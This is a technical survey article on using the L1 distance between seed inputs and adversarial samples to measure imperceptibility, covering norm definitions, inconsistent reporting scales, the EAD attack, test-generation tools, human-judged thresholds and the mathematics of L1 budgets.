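# L1 distance between seed inputs and adversarial samples as a measure of imperceptibility

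## Seed inputs, adversarial samples and what the L1 distance counts

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The original input, which the model handled correctly, is the seed input. Researchers often measure how far apart the two are with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding values. They commonly treat a small L1 distance as evidence that a person would not notice the alteration.

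Much of the research concerns image classifiers, models that take in a picture and name the object in it. A classifier receives the picture as a list of numbers, each of which is one coordinate of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 coordinates. The perturbation is the adversarial sample minus the seed, coordinate by coordinate.

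### The panda

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made hard-to-see changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly. The network then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". The paper named such inputs "adversarial examples". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) called them "adversarial samples" in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses "seed" for the correctly classified starting point.

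*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the field's best-known picture, a photograph of a panda. Google's classifier GoogLeNet labels the original correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the network's error, then moved every coordinate by one step ε in the direction that increased the error. The step was the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record, one level on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photograph looks the same, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon.

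"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a mostly arithmetic explanation for why a faint change can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, moving every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the largest single change stays at ε. The L1 distance, εn, also grows with n. For the paper's panda image it is roughly 150,000 intensity levels, although no coordinate moved by more than one.

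Papers often conflate two reasons for keeping the change small. One is that the correct answer has to stay the same, because otherwise the model has made no mistake. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a more precise argument for the very smallest changes. A camera or file format that stores 256 levels already discards anything finer, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences below that precision.

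The other reason is that a person might be watching. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of someone wearing a disguise at an airport. If a guard sees through the disguise, the guard can detain the wearer, and the face-recognition system's output no longer matters much.

Sharif and colleagues write the usual definition as three conditions. For a classifier F, a seed x with correct class c, a distance D and a threshold ε, the altered input x′ is adversarial if

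$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(x') \neq c, \qquad D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon.$$

The third condition has to substitute for both the correct label of x′ and a person's view of the image, since the definition includes neither. According to *Feature Squeezing*, researchers use a distance and a cut-off because an image's true label depends on human perception, which is hard to model or test.

The substitution can fail at the first of its two jobs. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shows altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour thumbnails, at increasing L1 distances. At a distance of 10, a truck is still easy to recognize. Further up the range, a picture of a deer keeps its colours but no longer has a clear label, and at 1,000 the image is unrecognizable. A classifier that gives this last image a different label from the original hasn't clearly made a mistake.

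### Four distances

Write the seed as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the adversarial sample as $x' = (x'_1, \dots, x'_n)$. Four distances turn up throughout the literature:

- L0, the number of coordinates that changed: $\|x'-x\|_0 = \#\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}$
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: $\|x'-x\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x'_i - x_i|$
- L2, the straight-line or Euclidean distance: $\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$
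- L-infinity, the largest single change: $\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$

L1 is also called Manhattan distance, as Li, Li and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *Security Matters*. For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or coordinates. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds one to their L0 but would add three to a count of coordinates.

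A row of ten grey pixels, all at level 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, could be altered by adding 2 to every pixel or by adding 20 to only one.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to all ten pixels | 10 | 20 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Add 20 to one pixel | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

L1 is the only one of the four distances that gives both rows the same value. It adds up the sizes of the changes, wherever they occur, so ten changes of 2 and one change of 20 both total 20. L2 squares the changes before adding them, so the single large change counts for more. L-infinity is the size of the largest change, and L0 is the number of changes.

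The same applies to attacks that work under an L1 budget, which is the largest L1 distance permitted. As Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) put it in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, the budget limits how much an attacker may change an image but not how the attacker distributes that change.

### Three scales for one number

Published L1 figures come in at least three forms, which differ by factors of hundreds to millions. Shirian and colleagues scale each coordinate from 0 to 1 and report the sum. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, also report the sum but keep the file's 0-to-255 scale. Others report a mean, dividing the 0-to-1 sum by the size of the input. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which attacks commercial chatbots that accept pictures, reports a mean of 0.030 for its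 own method. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, report a normalized L1 of 0.0269 for theirs.

The 2025 paper calculates its mean by dividing by the "pixel number", which could mean pixels or coordinates, a difference of a factor of three. Its results suggest fairly strongly that it means coordinates, because the L1 values reported for one rival attack (0.015, 0.030 and 0.059) closely follow the caps on any single coordinate (0.016, 0.031 and 0.063).

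L1 figures can be converted if the scale and the number of coordinates are known. Multiplying a 0-to-1 sum by 255 gives the 0-to-255 sum, and dividing a sum by the number of coordinates gives the mean. The table converts the 0.030 above and the two main L1 budgets of Shirian and colleagues, which are 20 for photographs from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled pictures) and 4 for CIFAR-10 thumbnails. It assumes the usual 224-by-224 input for ImageNet.

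| Figure as published | Coordinates | Sum, 0–1 scale | Sum, 0–255 scale | Mean per coordinate, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030, chatbot attack | 150,528 | about 4,500 | about 1,150,000 | 0.030 |
| 20, ImageNet budget | 150,528 | 20 | 5,100 | 0.00013 |
| 4, CIFAR-10 budget | 3,072 | 4 | 1,020 | 0.0013 |

An attack reported as "L1 = 0.030" has a total L1 distance more than 200 times larger than one reported as "L1 = 20", though a reader who saw only those figures in two abstracts would probably think it the gentler attack. The two budgets can mislead in a similar way. A budget of 20 sounds looser than a budget of 4, but it allows only a tenth as much change per coordinate because the ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates.

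The scale of an L1 distance can sometimes be inferred from the image. The unrecognizable CIFAR-10 image at an L1 distance of 1,000 has 3,072 coordinates. If the unit were one level out of 255, a distance of 1,000 could change a third of the coordinates by one level each, or about four of them across the full range, and either way the image would still be recognizable. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same distance changes each coordinate by an average of a third of the full range, which is enough to make the image unrecognizable. The scale of the panda example is also easy to misread. Goodfellow and colleagues give its step as .007, which is one level in GoogLeNet's internal units but would be nearly two levels on a 0-to-1 scale.

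Reporting the mean L1 distance per coordinate removes the direct dependence on input size, but it can hide large changes to a few coordinates. Li and colleagues warn that averaging the Euclidean distance over very many dimensions can understate the distortion, and the same problem applies to L1. Changing one coordinate of a 224-by-224 RGB photograph from 0 to 1 raises the mean by less than 0.00001.

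### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Even when the scale is clear, a report of a small distance should state what the distance is evidence of. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists what different attackers would need, and the list distinguishes three properties that are often treated as one under the word "imperceptible".

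The change cannot be seen when the adversarial sample is compared with its seed. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" for this because it implies a comparison with a starting point. The panda image is the standard example.

**The sample raises no suspicion on its own.** An attacker might hide a command to a home voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The recording must sound ordinary to anyone in the room, but nobody there has heard an earlier version to compare it with, and there may never have been one.

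An alteration can be obvious and still preserve the input's meaning. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that detects copies. Viewers who want to watch the fight will put up with cropping or with footage filmed off a television screen, so these alterations don't harm the attacker.

If nobody can tell a sample from its seed, the sample keeps the seed's meaning and looks no more suspicious. But a sample can have both of these properties and still be visibly different from its seed. Evidence for one property is therefore easy to mistake for evidence of another. Papernot and colleagues changed about 4% of the input features on average, fooled their network 97% of the time, and found that people still classified the samples correctly. This is good evidence that the samples kept their meaning, but it doesn't show whether those people could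 see the altered pixels.

The L1 distance is most directly relevant when a viewer compares the seed and the adversarial sample side by side, because computing it requires both. A viewer who sees only the sample has no seed to compare it with. The term "imperceptible" is therefore useful only if it comes with the setting in which a person does not notice the change and whether the seed is on display.

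Some recent papers distinguish small measured distortion from imperceptibility. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its perturbation as small and within budget but makes "no claim of invisibility", because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, says that lower values on two image measures other than L1 support a claim of lower measured distortion, but not of human imperceptibility.

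### One threshold per seed

In psychology, the just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer reports noticing, by convention one detected at least half the time. It depends on the observer and the situation as well as the picture, so somebody looking for tampering will report fainter changes than somebody scrolling past. Sen and colleagues measured it by letting people strengthen a perturbation one key press at a time and submit the image once it looked just different from the original. Participants could return to the seed at any time, so the thresholds apply when viewers can compare the image with its seed.

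Using a distance to measure imperceptibility assumes that it corresponds to these just noticeable differences. Papers mostly leave this assumption unstated. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says that the two pictures look identical to the human eye and, in the next sentence, restates this mathematically as a very small distance between them. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls indistinguishability an implicit assumption of most work in the field, and one that is not well founded when such distances are used to test it. Sharif and colleagues spell out that the assumption runs in both directions, so that a distance below the threshold means a person will not perceive the difference, "and vice versa".

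Sen and colleagues turned it into a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. For the L1 distance it says that every seed x has a threshold r(x) such that a typical observer

- notices no difference whenever $\|x'-x\|_1 < r(x)$, and
- notices a difference whenever $\|x'-x\|_1 \geq r(x)$.

This version of the hypothesis is generous because the threshold can vary from one seed to the next. A busy photograph may hide a larger change than a plain one, whereas an attack with a single L1 budget for a whole dataset needs one value small enough to go unnoticed in every picture. But the threshold cannot depend on where the change falls. The two altered rows of ten pixels both lie at an L1 distance of 20 from the same seed, so under the hypothesis an observer must notice either both the slight increase across the whole row and the single pixel at 120, or neither.

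## Published practice: how attacks and testing tools report the L1 distance

Papers that report an L1 distance seldom test whether viewers have such a threshold. Their reasons for using L1 are mostly mathematical or practical.

### Reasons for choosing L1

Computing the L1 distance takes one subtraction and one addition per coordinate, without a second network or human viewers. This simplicity is probably part of its appeal, although authors tend to give more mathematical reasons.

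The L1 distance is easy to interpret because, for images of the same size, it ranks samples in the same order as the average change per coordinate. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) reports this average as the "L1 norm per pixel".

A more technical reason is that L1 can replace L0 in an optimization. An attacker who wants to change as few coordinates as possible would minimize L0, but L0 jumps by one as soon as a coordinate changes at all, so it has no slope for an algorithm to follow. L1 has a slope almost everywhere and is convex, meaning it has no dips in which a search could get stuck. Minimizing it also tends to leave many coordinates unchanged. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives this argument and notes that L1 has long been used to remove noise from images. It also calls L1 the "total variation" of the perturbation,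 but in image processing that phrase usually refers to differences between neighbouring pixels, which L1 ignores.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* uses L1 "simply because it has been used by prior works" and concedes in its appendix that the measure is not ideal.

None of these reasons is about what people see. The argument from L0 comes closest, but it would support L1 as a measure of imperceptibility only if changes to a few pixels were hard to notice, and a few white pixels on a black background are easy to see.

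### The elastic-net attack

The best-developed case for L1 comes from EAD, short for "elastic-net attack to deep neural networks". Chen and colleagues started from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and added an L1 penalty. For a seed x and a chosen wrong label t, EAD looks for the image x′ that minimizes

$$c \cdot f(x', t) + \beta \|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

with every coordinate between 0 and 1. The term f falls as the network's score for t overtakes its scores for all other labels. It stops falling once the lead reaches a margin κ, which the paper calls the confidence. The constant c sets how much fooling the network matters, and β sets how much the L1 distance matters. With β at zero, EAD reduces to Carlini and Wagner's attack.

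In each round of the search, EAD first moves the image in the direction that lowers the fooling term and the L2 term together. It then resets any coordinate within β of its seed value to that value, and moves every other coordinate β closer to its seed value. At the end, EAD picks the successful image with the smallest L1 distance or the smallest combined penalty.

Chen and colleagues mainly report how well their attack fools networks. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, nearly 99% of the samples made against an ordinary network also fooled one trained with defensive distillation. Their evidence about how the samples look is a set of pictures, including an ostrich that the classifier Inception-v3 labels "safe", "shoe shop" or "vacuum" depending on the perturbation.

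A research group had invited attacks on its hardened MNIST classifier, on the condition that no pixel change by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) objected that this L-infinity cap rules out attacks that change a few pixels a lot and still look clean. They compared EAD with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' attack in many small steps, up to a cap. They made the samples from 1,000 test digits using three undefended networks, then tried them on the hardened one. The results below are for attacks that accept any wrong label.

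| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.19 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.28 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.68 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, cap 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

Sharma and Chen printed digits from the first and last rows side by side. The largest pixel change is the same in both, but the L1 distance is 14 times larger for PGD, and Sharma and Chen judged the EAD digits clearly less distorted. The two attacks succeed at very different rates, so EAD at κ = 50 is a fairer comparison with PGD. Its L1 distance is still about a fifth of PGD's, although its largest pixel change averages almost the full range.

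This is decent evidence against using L-infinity alone. It is much weaker evidence for L1, because L2 falls too and the pictures are consistent with either measure. PGD at this cap also shifts the average pixel by about a third of the full range, which almost any measure that adds up changes would detect. Only the authors viewed the images. In the supplement they reverse the inference, concluding that PGD's perturbations must be visible because its L1 and L2 distances are large.

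### Four testing tools

Software testers have adopted these distances in tools that automatically search for inputs on which a network fails. The four tools below start from seed inputs and report how far the generated inputs are from the seeds, but their authors disagree about whether a large distance is good.

| Tool | Distance reported | Preferred | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLV (2016) | L1 and L2 | Small | Closeness to the seed |
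| DeepXplore (2017) | L1 | Large | Diversity of the tests |
| DLFuzz (2018) | L2 | Small | Imperceptibility |
| HDTest (2021) | L1 and L2 | Small | Less perturbation |

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, built DLV to search exhaustively for errors around a seed. The user chooses a norm and the size of the region around each seed, and DLV assumes, without checking, that a person could not tell the images in that region apart. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can recognize the modifications.

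"Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks" compares DLV with two earlier attacks on 500 MNIST digits. At the settings where all three succeeded at least 97% of the time, the average L1 distance was 0.02 for Papernot and colleagues' attack, 0.09 for DLV and 0.25 for Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. These must be averages per pixel, because a summed L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance, and each L1 figure here is smaller than the L2 figure reported with it. Multiplying by the 784 pixels gives sums of roughly 16, 71 and 196.

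The ranking of attacks by distance can depend on the norm. With a step of 0.2, the one-step attack had an average L1 distance of 0.12, twice the 0.06 of DLV at its middle setting, but its average L2 distance was smaller, at 0.15 against 0.22. The table does not show which of the two sets of digits looks more like the originals.

Huang and colleagues also show an image of a 7 for which DLV found a sample at an L1 distance of 0.02, against 0.03 for Papernot and colleagues' attack. Both attacks changed each chosen pixel by up to the full range. The L1 and L2 figures are consistent with about 16 fully switched pixels for DLV and about 23 for the other attack. Even 16 such pixels would be easy to see on a 28-by-28 digit.

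*HDTest* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tests a different kind of classifier, which encodes each image as a very long list of +1s and −1s. HDTest repeatedly alters images of digits at random, keeping the most promising versions, until the label changes. Ma and colleagues prefer small distances because they mean "less perturbation added to the image". Random noise over the whole image gave the smallest normalized L1 distance, 0.58, but needed about 12 rounds per sample. Gaussian noise needed 1.5 rounds and gave a distance of 2.91.

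Shifting the digit produced the largest L1 distance, 10.19, for an average shift of about four pixels. Ma and colleagues do not count this against the method, because a shift changes pixels all over the image and they consider the distances not meaningful in that case. They are right that the digit is still legible. However, the shifted digits have an average L2 distance of 0.68, which is within the example limit they give for "invisible" changes (an L2 distance below 1), even though anyone comparing the image with its seed would see that the digit had moved by about a seventh of the image's width.

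*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the same altered image to several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. In one example, a driving network steers correctly on a road scene but turns towards the guardrail when the picture is slightly darker. DeepXplore is also designed to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate above a set level.

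Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without coverage as a goal, to see whether pursuing coverage made the tests more varied. They measured "diversity" as the average L1 distance between the generated images and their seeds. With coverage as a goal, it rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first experiment, from 194.6 to 253.2 in the second and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the third. The number of failures found fell each time, for example from 871 to 776. They accepted this drop because a tester can inflate the count with tiny variations on an image that already fails, which all expose the same fault.

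These figures are much more likely to be on a 0-to-1 scale than in 8-bit levels. In 8-bit levels, an L1 distance of 237.9 would be an average change of less than a third of a level per pixel, which nobody could see. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average pixel changes by 0.30 of the full range, or by 0.36 when DeepXplore is set to increase coverage.

Sharma and Chen's PGD digits come from the same dataset and have an average L1 distance of 270.5. They took this as a sign that the samples were so distorted as to be "less adversarial in nature". In the same year, Pei and colleagues treated a rise to 283.3 as an improvement. Both readings are defensible, because an attacker wants to stay near the seed and a tester may want to explore far from it. The L1 distance measures only how much the image changed, so any conclusion about visibility needs a separate argument. Pei and colleagues didn't need one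 because they kept the correct label stable by other means, such as allowing only changes in lighting.

L1 distance from the seed is also a questionable measure of diversity, because the calculation doesn't compare the generated images with one another. A hundred identical images, each at an L1 distance of 283 from the seed, would score 283.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, wanted DeepXplore's coverage without the large changes. They describe DeepXplore's perturbations as visible and their own as imperceptible. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was 8.26 for DeepXplore and about 0.27 for DLFuzz. DLFuzz applies a limit of 0.02 "to ensure the imperceptibility", but only to the intermediate images that it keeps for further alteration. An image that changes the network's answer goes into the results whatever its distance, which explains how the MNIST average can be more than ten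 times the limit. Guo and colleagues' inspection of all 366 of their adversarial samples is better evidence, although they were judging their own output. They found none whose identity had changed and thought the perturbations imperceptible.

### Thresholds set by eye

A few papers have chosen an L1 limit by looking at altered images. Luo and colleagues viewed a few hundred adversarial samples made from ImageNet photographs with two attacks. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack mostly changes the area around the object, while Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack changes the whole picture evenly. For both, the perturbation became slightly visible at an L1 distance of about 15 levels per pixel, but the L-infinity threshold was about 100 for the first attack and 15 for the second.

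This counts in favour of L1, since one value served for two differently shaped perturbations, but the value is rough. Luo and colleagues say that the values depend heavily on the image and the network. The concentrated perturbation was visible in almost all cases above 15, so in many photographs it must have become visible at a lower value. A limit meant to keep changes unnoticed in most pictures would have to be below 15.

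"Per pixel" here must mean per coordinate. The one-step attack moves every coordinate by the same amount, so the average change per coordinate equals the largest change. Luo and colleagues report 15 for both. Dividing by the number of pixels would have given 45.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* counts any attack beyond an L1 distance of 60 as a failure, because some attacks "succeeded" by ruining the image. Its authors chose this limit after examining several CIFAR-10 images. They would have preferred changes that nobody can see, because those leave no doubt about the correct label, but they deliberately set the limit higher, at the point where the original object is only just recognizable. They used the same limit for MNIST, where it allows almost four times as much change per coordinate because the images are smaller.

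*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent threshold, an L1 budget of 20. The paper studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble beside a candidate's name. The attacker compromises a ballot printer and adds faint marks to blank bubbles to get the classifier to count them as votes. Six US election security experts looked at printed samples and chose an imperceptible level for each attack by majority vote. Their options for the L1 attack were 2, 4, 8, 20, 200 and 2,000.

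The table converts the thresholds to a common scale. The conversion assumes that Luo and colleagues used 224-by-224 photographs and that the limit of 60 is on a 0-to-1 scale. The pictures at larger distances imply that 0-to-1 scale.

| Threshold | Viewers | What it marks | Coordinates | Sum, 0–1 scale | Mean per coordinate, levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 15 per pixel | The authors | Slightly visible in almost all cases | 150,528 | about 8,900 | 15 |
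| *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, 60 on CIFAR-10 | The authors | Edge of recognizability | 3,072 | 60 | 5.0 |
| The same limit on MNIST | None reported | Carried over | 784 | 60 | 19.5 |
| Kamal and colleagues, 20 | Six experts | Imperceptible in print | 2,000 | 20 | 2.6 |

A mean change of 5 levels supposedly makes a CIFAR-10 thumbnail barely recognizable, yet Luo and colleagues describe a change of 15 as only slightly visible in a photograph. This may be partly because a thumbnail has little detail to lose, and the attacks also distribute their changes differently. A threshold from one of these papers would be a poor guide to images in another.

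The ballot study allows a further check because the same panel of six people judged several kinds of perturbation on the same kind of image. Each bubble image has 2,000 grey pixels, so the limits on the other attacks also cap the L1 distance. The table shows this maximum for the level the panel chose and for the next level up.

| Attack | Level chosen | Largest possible L1 | Next level up | Largest possible L1 |
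|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 budget | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| L-infinity cap, any pixels | 16/255 | 125 | 32/255 | 251 |
| L0 limit, any size of change | 1 pixel | 1 | 10 pixels | 10 |
| 20 pixels with a cap on each | 64/255 | 5 | 255/255 | 20 |

If the panel chose the highest level that it considered imperceptible, it rejected ten freely changed pixels, with a total L1 distance of at most 10, but accepted a faint change across the whole image that could total 125. The true total was probably lower, since white paper cannot get any whiter, but even half of 125 would be at least six times the distance of the rejected pixels, so no single L1 threshold fits both decisions.

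The L1 threshold is uncertain because nobody tried a value between 20 and 200. The samples were also laser-printed, and printing alters a perturbation. Among the digital samples, L2 attacks did at least as well as any other attack against all four classifiers trained on realistic voter marks. After printing and scanning, the L1 attack did best against three of the four.

### From custom to security system

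Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm, such as L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity. Each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. About 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

Sen and colleagues' 2019 count is good evidence of what was customary among influential papers at the time. It can't establish whether the norms are valid, because researchers who copy a measure from an earlier paper have not tested it again. Showing that the norms are invalid takes an experiment with viewers, such as the one Sen and colleagues went on to run.

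Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper started the field, posed their problem as finding the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm, but Luo and colleagues state that the attack minimizes the L1 norm. The L1 reading probably comes from Szegedy and colleagues' search formula, which contains a penalty written c|r|, with single bars and no subscript. Szegedy and colleagues also reported the size of their perturbations as a root-mean-square, which is an L2 quantity. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, this attack caused more errors than the one-step attack at the same L1 distance, but an attack that minimizes L2 would be expected to do that too.

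Online services use perceptual hashes to recognize known images without storing or sharing them. These hashes are short codes meant to be similar for similar-looking pictures, but attackers can defeat them with small changes to an image. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates*, designed a hash that lets a server work out from two codes whether the images lie within a chosen L1 bound. Their reason for expecting this to catch look-alikes is indirect, because it relies on L2 distance. Many attacks keep L2 small, researchers have used it to measure perceptual similarity, and L1 is mathematically related to it.

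For large images, the L1 distance is only loosely related to the L2 distance. Asghar and colleagues show that a server can catch every image within an L2 distance of t′ by setting the L1 threshold to t′ multiplied by the square root of the number of coordinates. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the multiplier is 388. A threshold that high can also catch images much farther away in L2 if their changes are concentrated in a few coordinates. Running time also grows with the square of the threshold. Asghar and colleagues split a photograph of this size into 1,000 blocks and report 0.0128 seconds per block for changes of up to 1%, and up to 0.2641 seconds for 14%. Processing the blocks one after another would take about 13 seconds for 1% and up to about 264 seconds for 14%, although a server could process many at once.

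The hash adds up the increases and the decreases separately, so it doesn't test the ordinary L1 distance either. It flags a pair of images only if both sums are below half the threshold t. Brightening an entire photograph by one level out of 255 leaves it looking the same, but the increases add up to about 150,000 levels. A server comparing whole photographs would therefore flag the pair only if t were above about 300,000.

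## Mathematical analysis: what a fixed L1 distance allows

The square-root multiplier in Asghar and colleagues' hash comes from a general inequality between L1 and L2, and a similar one links L1 to L-infinity. Write δ for the perturbation and n for the number of coordinates. Then

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\sqrt{n}} \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{n} \le \|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_1.$$

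For the first pair, the square of the L1 distance equals the sum of the squared changes plus cross-products that are never negative, so L1 is at least as large as L2. The lower bound on L2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here means that the average of the squared changes is never smaller than the square of the average change. The second pair holds because the largest of n changes is at least their average and at most their total.

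Both distances reach their lower bounds when every coordinate changes by the same amount, and their upper bounds when one coordinate carries the whole change. Turned round, the same inequalities bound L1 by the other two:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_1 \le n\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

If only k coordinates change, k can replace n throughout.

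The largest change to any coordinate can be no greater than the L1 distance, whatever the size of the image. On a 0-to-1 scale, no coordinate can change by more than 1, so an L1 distance of 1 or more puts no further limit on the largest change. The lower bounds fall as n grows, so the faintest and harshest perturbations with the same L1 distance differ more in a larger image.

The factors of n also make it hard to compare distances fairly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) discusses this for L2 and L-infinity. An L2 limit of η√n admits far more images than an L-infinity limit of η, so it will usually admit more problematic ones too. If both limits are η, the L-infinity limit admits more, so neither comparison settles which distance is better.

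### Two budgets from 2026

Shirian and colleagues use L1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Either budget lets an attacker make many tiny changes or a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could change each of an image's 3,072 coordinates by 0.33 of a grey level out of 255, or move four coordinates across the full range from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, the attacker could change every coordinate by 0.034 of a level, or move twenty across the full range. Turning a pixel from black to white takes three such moves, so twenty are enough for just under seven pixels.

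The evenly spread version can't exist in an ordinary image file. As *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) points out, pixels in these datasets take only the values 0, 1/255, 2/255, ..., 1, and an adversarial sample has to use the same values. A change of 0.33 of a level rounds to zero, so saving the image would erase the whole perturbation. The smallest change that survives is 1/255, so an L1 distance of B allows at most 255B changed coordinates.

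| | CIFAR-10, budget 4 | ImageNet, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Even spread, levels per coordinate | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Most coordinates that can change in an 8-bit file | 1,020 | 5,100 |
| Share of the image | 33% | 3.4% |
| Coordinates flipped at full range | 4 | 20 |
| Pixels turned from black to white | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| L2 distance in an 8-bit file if the attacker spends the whole budget | 0.125 to 2 | 0.28 to 4.5 |

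The L2 distance is at most the square root of the fixed L1 distance, which is lower than the general bound. This holds because no change exceeds 1, so squaring a change never makes it larger.

Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values and rounded the results to the nearest level. When rounding spoiled the attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed. They also warn that rounding matters more as perturbations get smaller, so an L1 figure from an attack that never rounds its output may be for an image that can't be saved.

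Rounding also puts the field's best-known adversarial example, the panda, over the ImageNet budget of 20. Its perturbation totals about 150,000 levels, or 590 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is nearly thirty times the budget. The budget therefore excludes a change that people can't see but allows six white pixels on a black background.

This counts against the hypothesis that each seed has a single L1 threshold. Suppose a photograph has a black area and nobody can see a one-level change across the whole picture. The photograph's threshold must then be above 590. But a solid white square of 14 by 14 pixels in the black area has an L1 distance of only 588, so the hypothesis implies that nobody would notice the square either.

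### Why L1 attacks concentrate

Most perturbations with a given L1 distance are spread out. For a random perturbation with a distance of 20 on an ImageNet photograph, the largest change averages about 0.4 of a level, ignoring rounding and the limits of the pixel range. Concentrated perturbations come from the attacker's search for the one that does the most damage.

Suppose that the model's loss, the error score that the attacker wants to raise, is linear near the seed. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for coordinate i, the amount by which the loss rises per unit of increase in that coordinate. The perturbation raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, and under an L1 budget B

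$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \max_i |g_i| \cdot \|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; B \max_i |g_i|.$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by using the whole L1 distance on the coordinate whose gradient is largest in absolute value, increasing that coordinate if the gradient is positive and decreasing it if the gradient is negative. A change of the same size to a coordinate with a smaller gradient raises the loss by less.

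An L-infinity limit, by contrast, gives each coordinate its own allowance ε, and the attacker can't transfer what one coordinate leaves unused to another. The attacker therefore does best by moving every coordinate by ε in its harmful direction, for a total gain of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This step produced the panda image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe both the L1 and L-infinity steps and call the L1 step inefficient because it updates only one coordinate per iteration.

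The pixel range stops an attacker from putting a budget of 20 into one coordinate. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step under this constraint. The attacker ranks the coordinates by gradient size, largest first, and pushes each in turn as far as the range allows in the harmful direction until the budget runs out. The last coordinate changed gets whatever remains. The table applies this to four coordinates with an L1 budget of 1, next to an L-infinity step with the same total.

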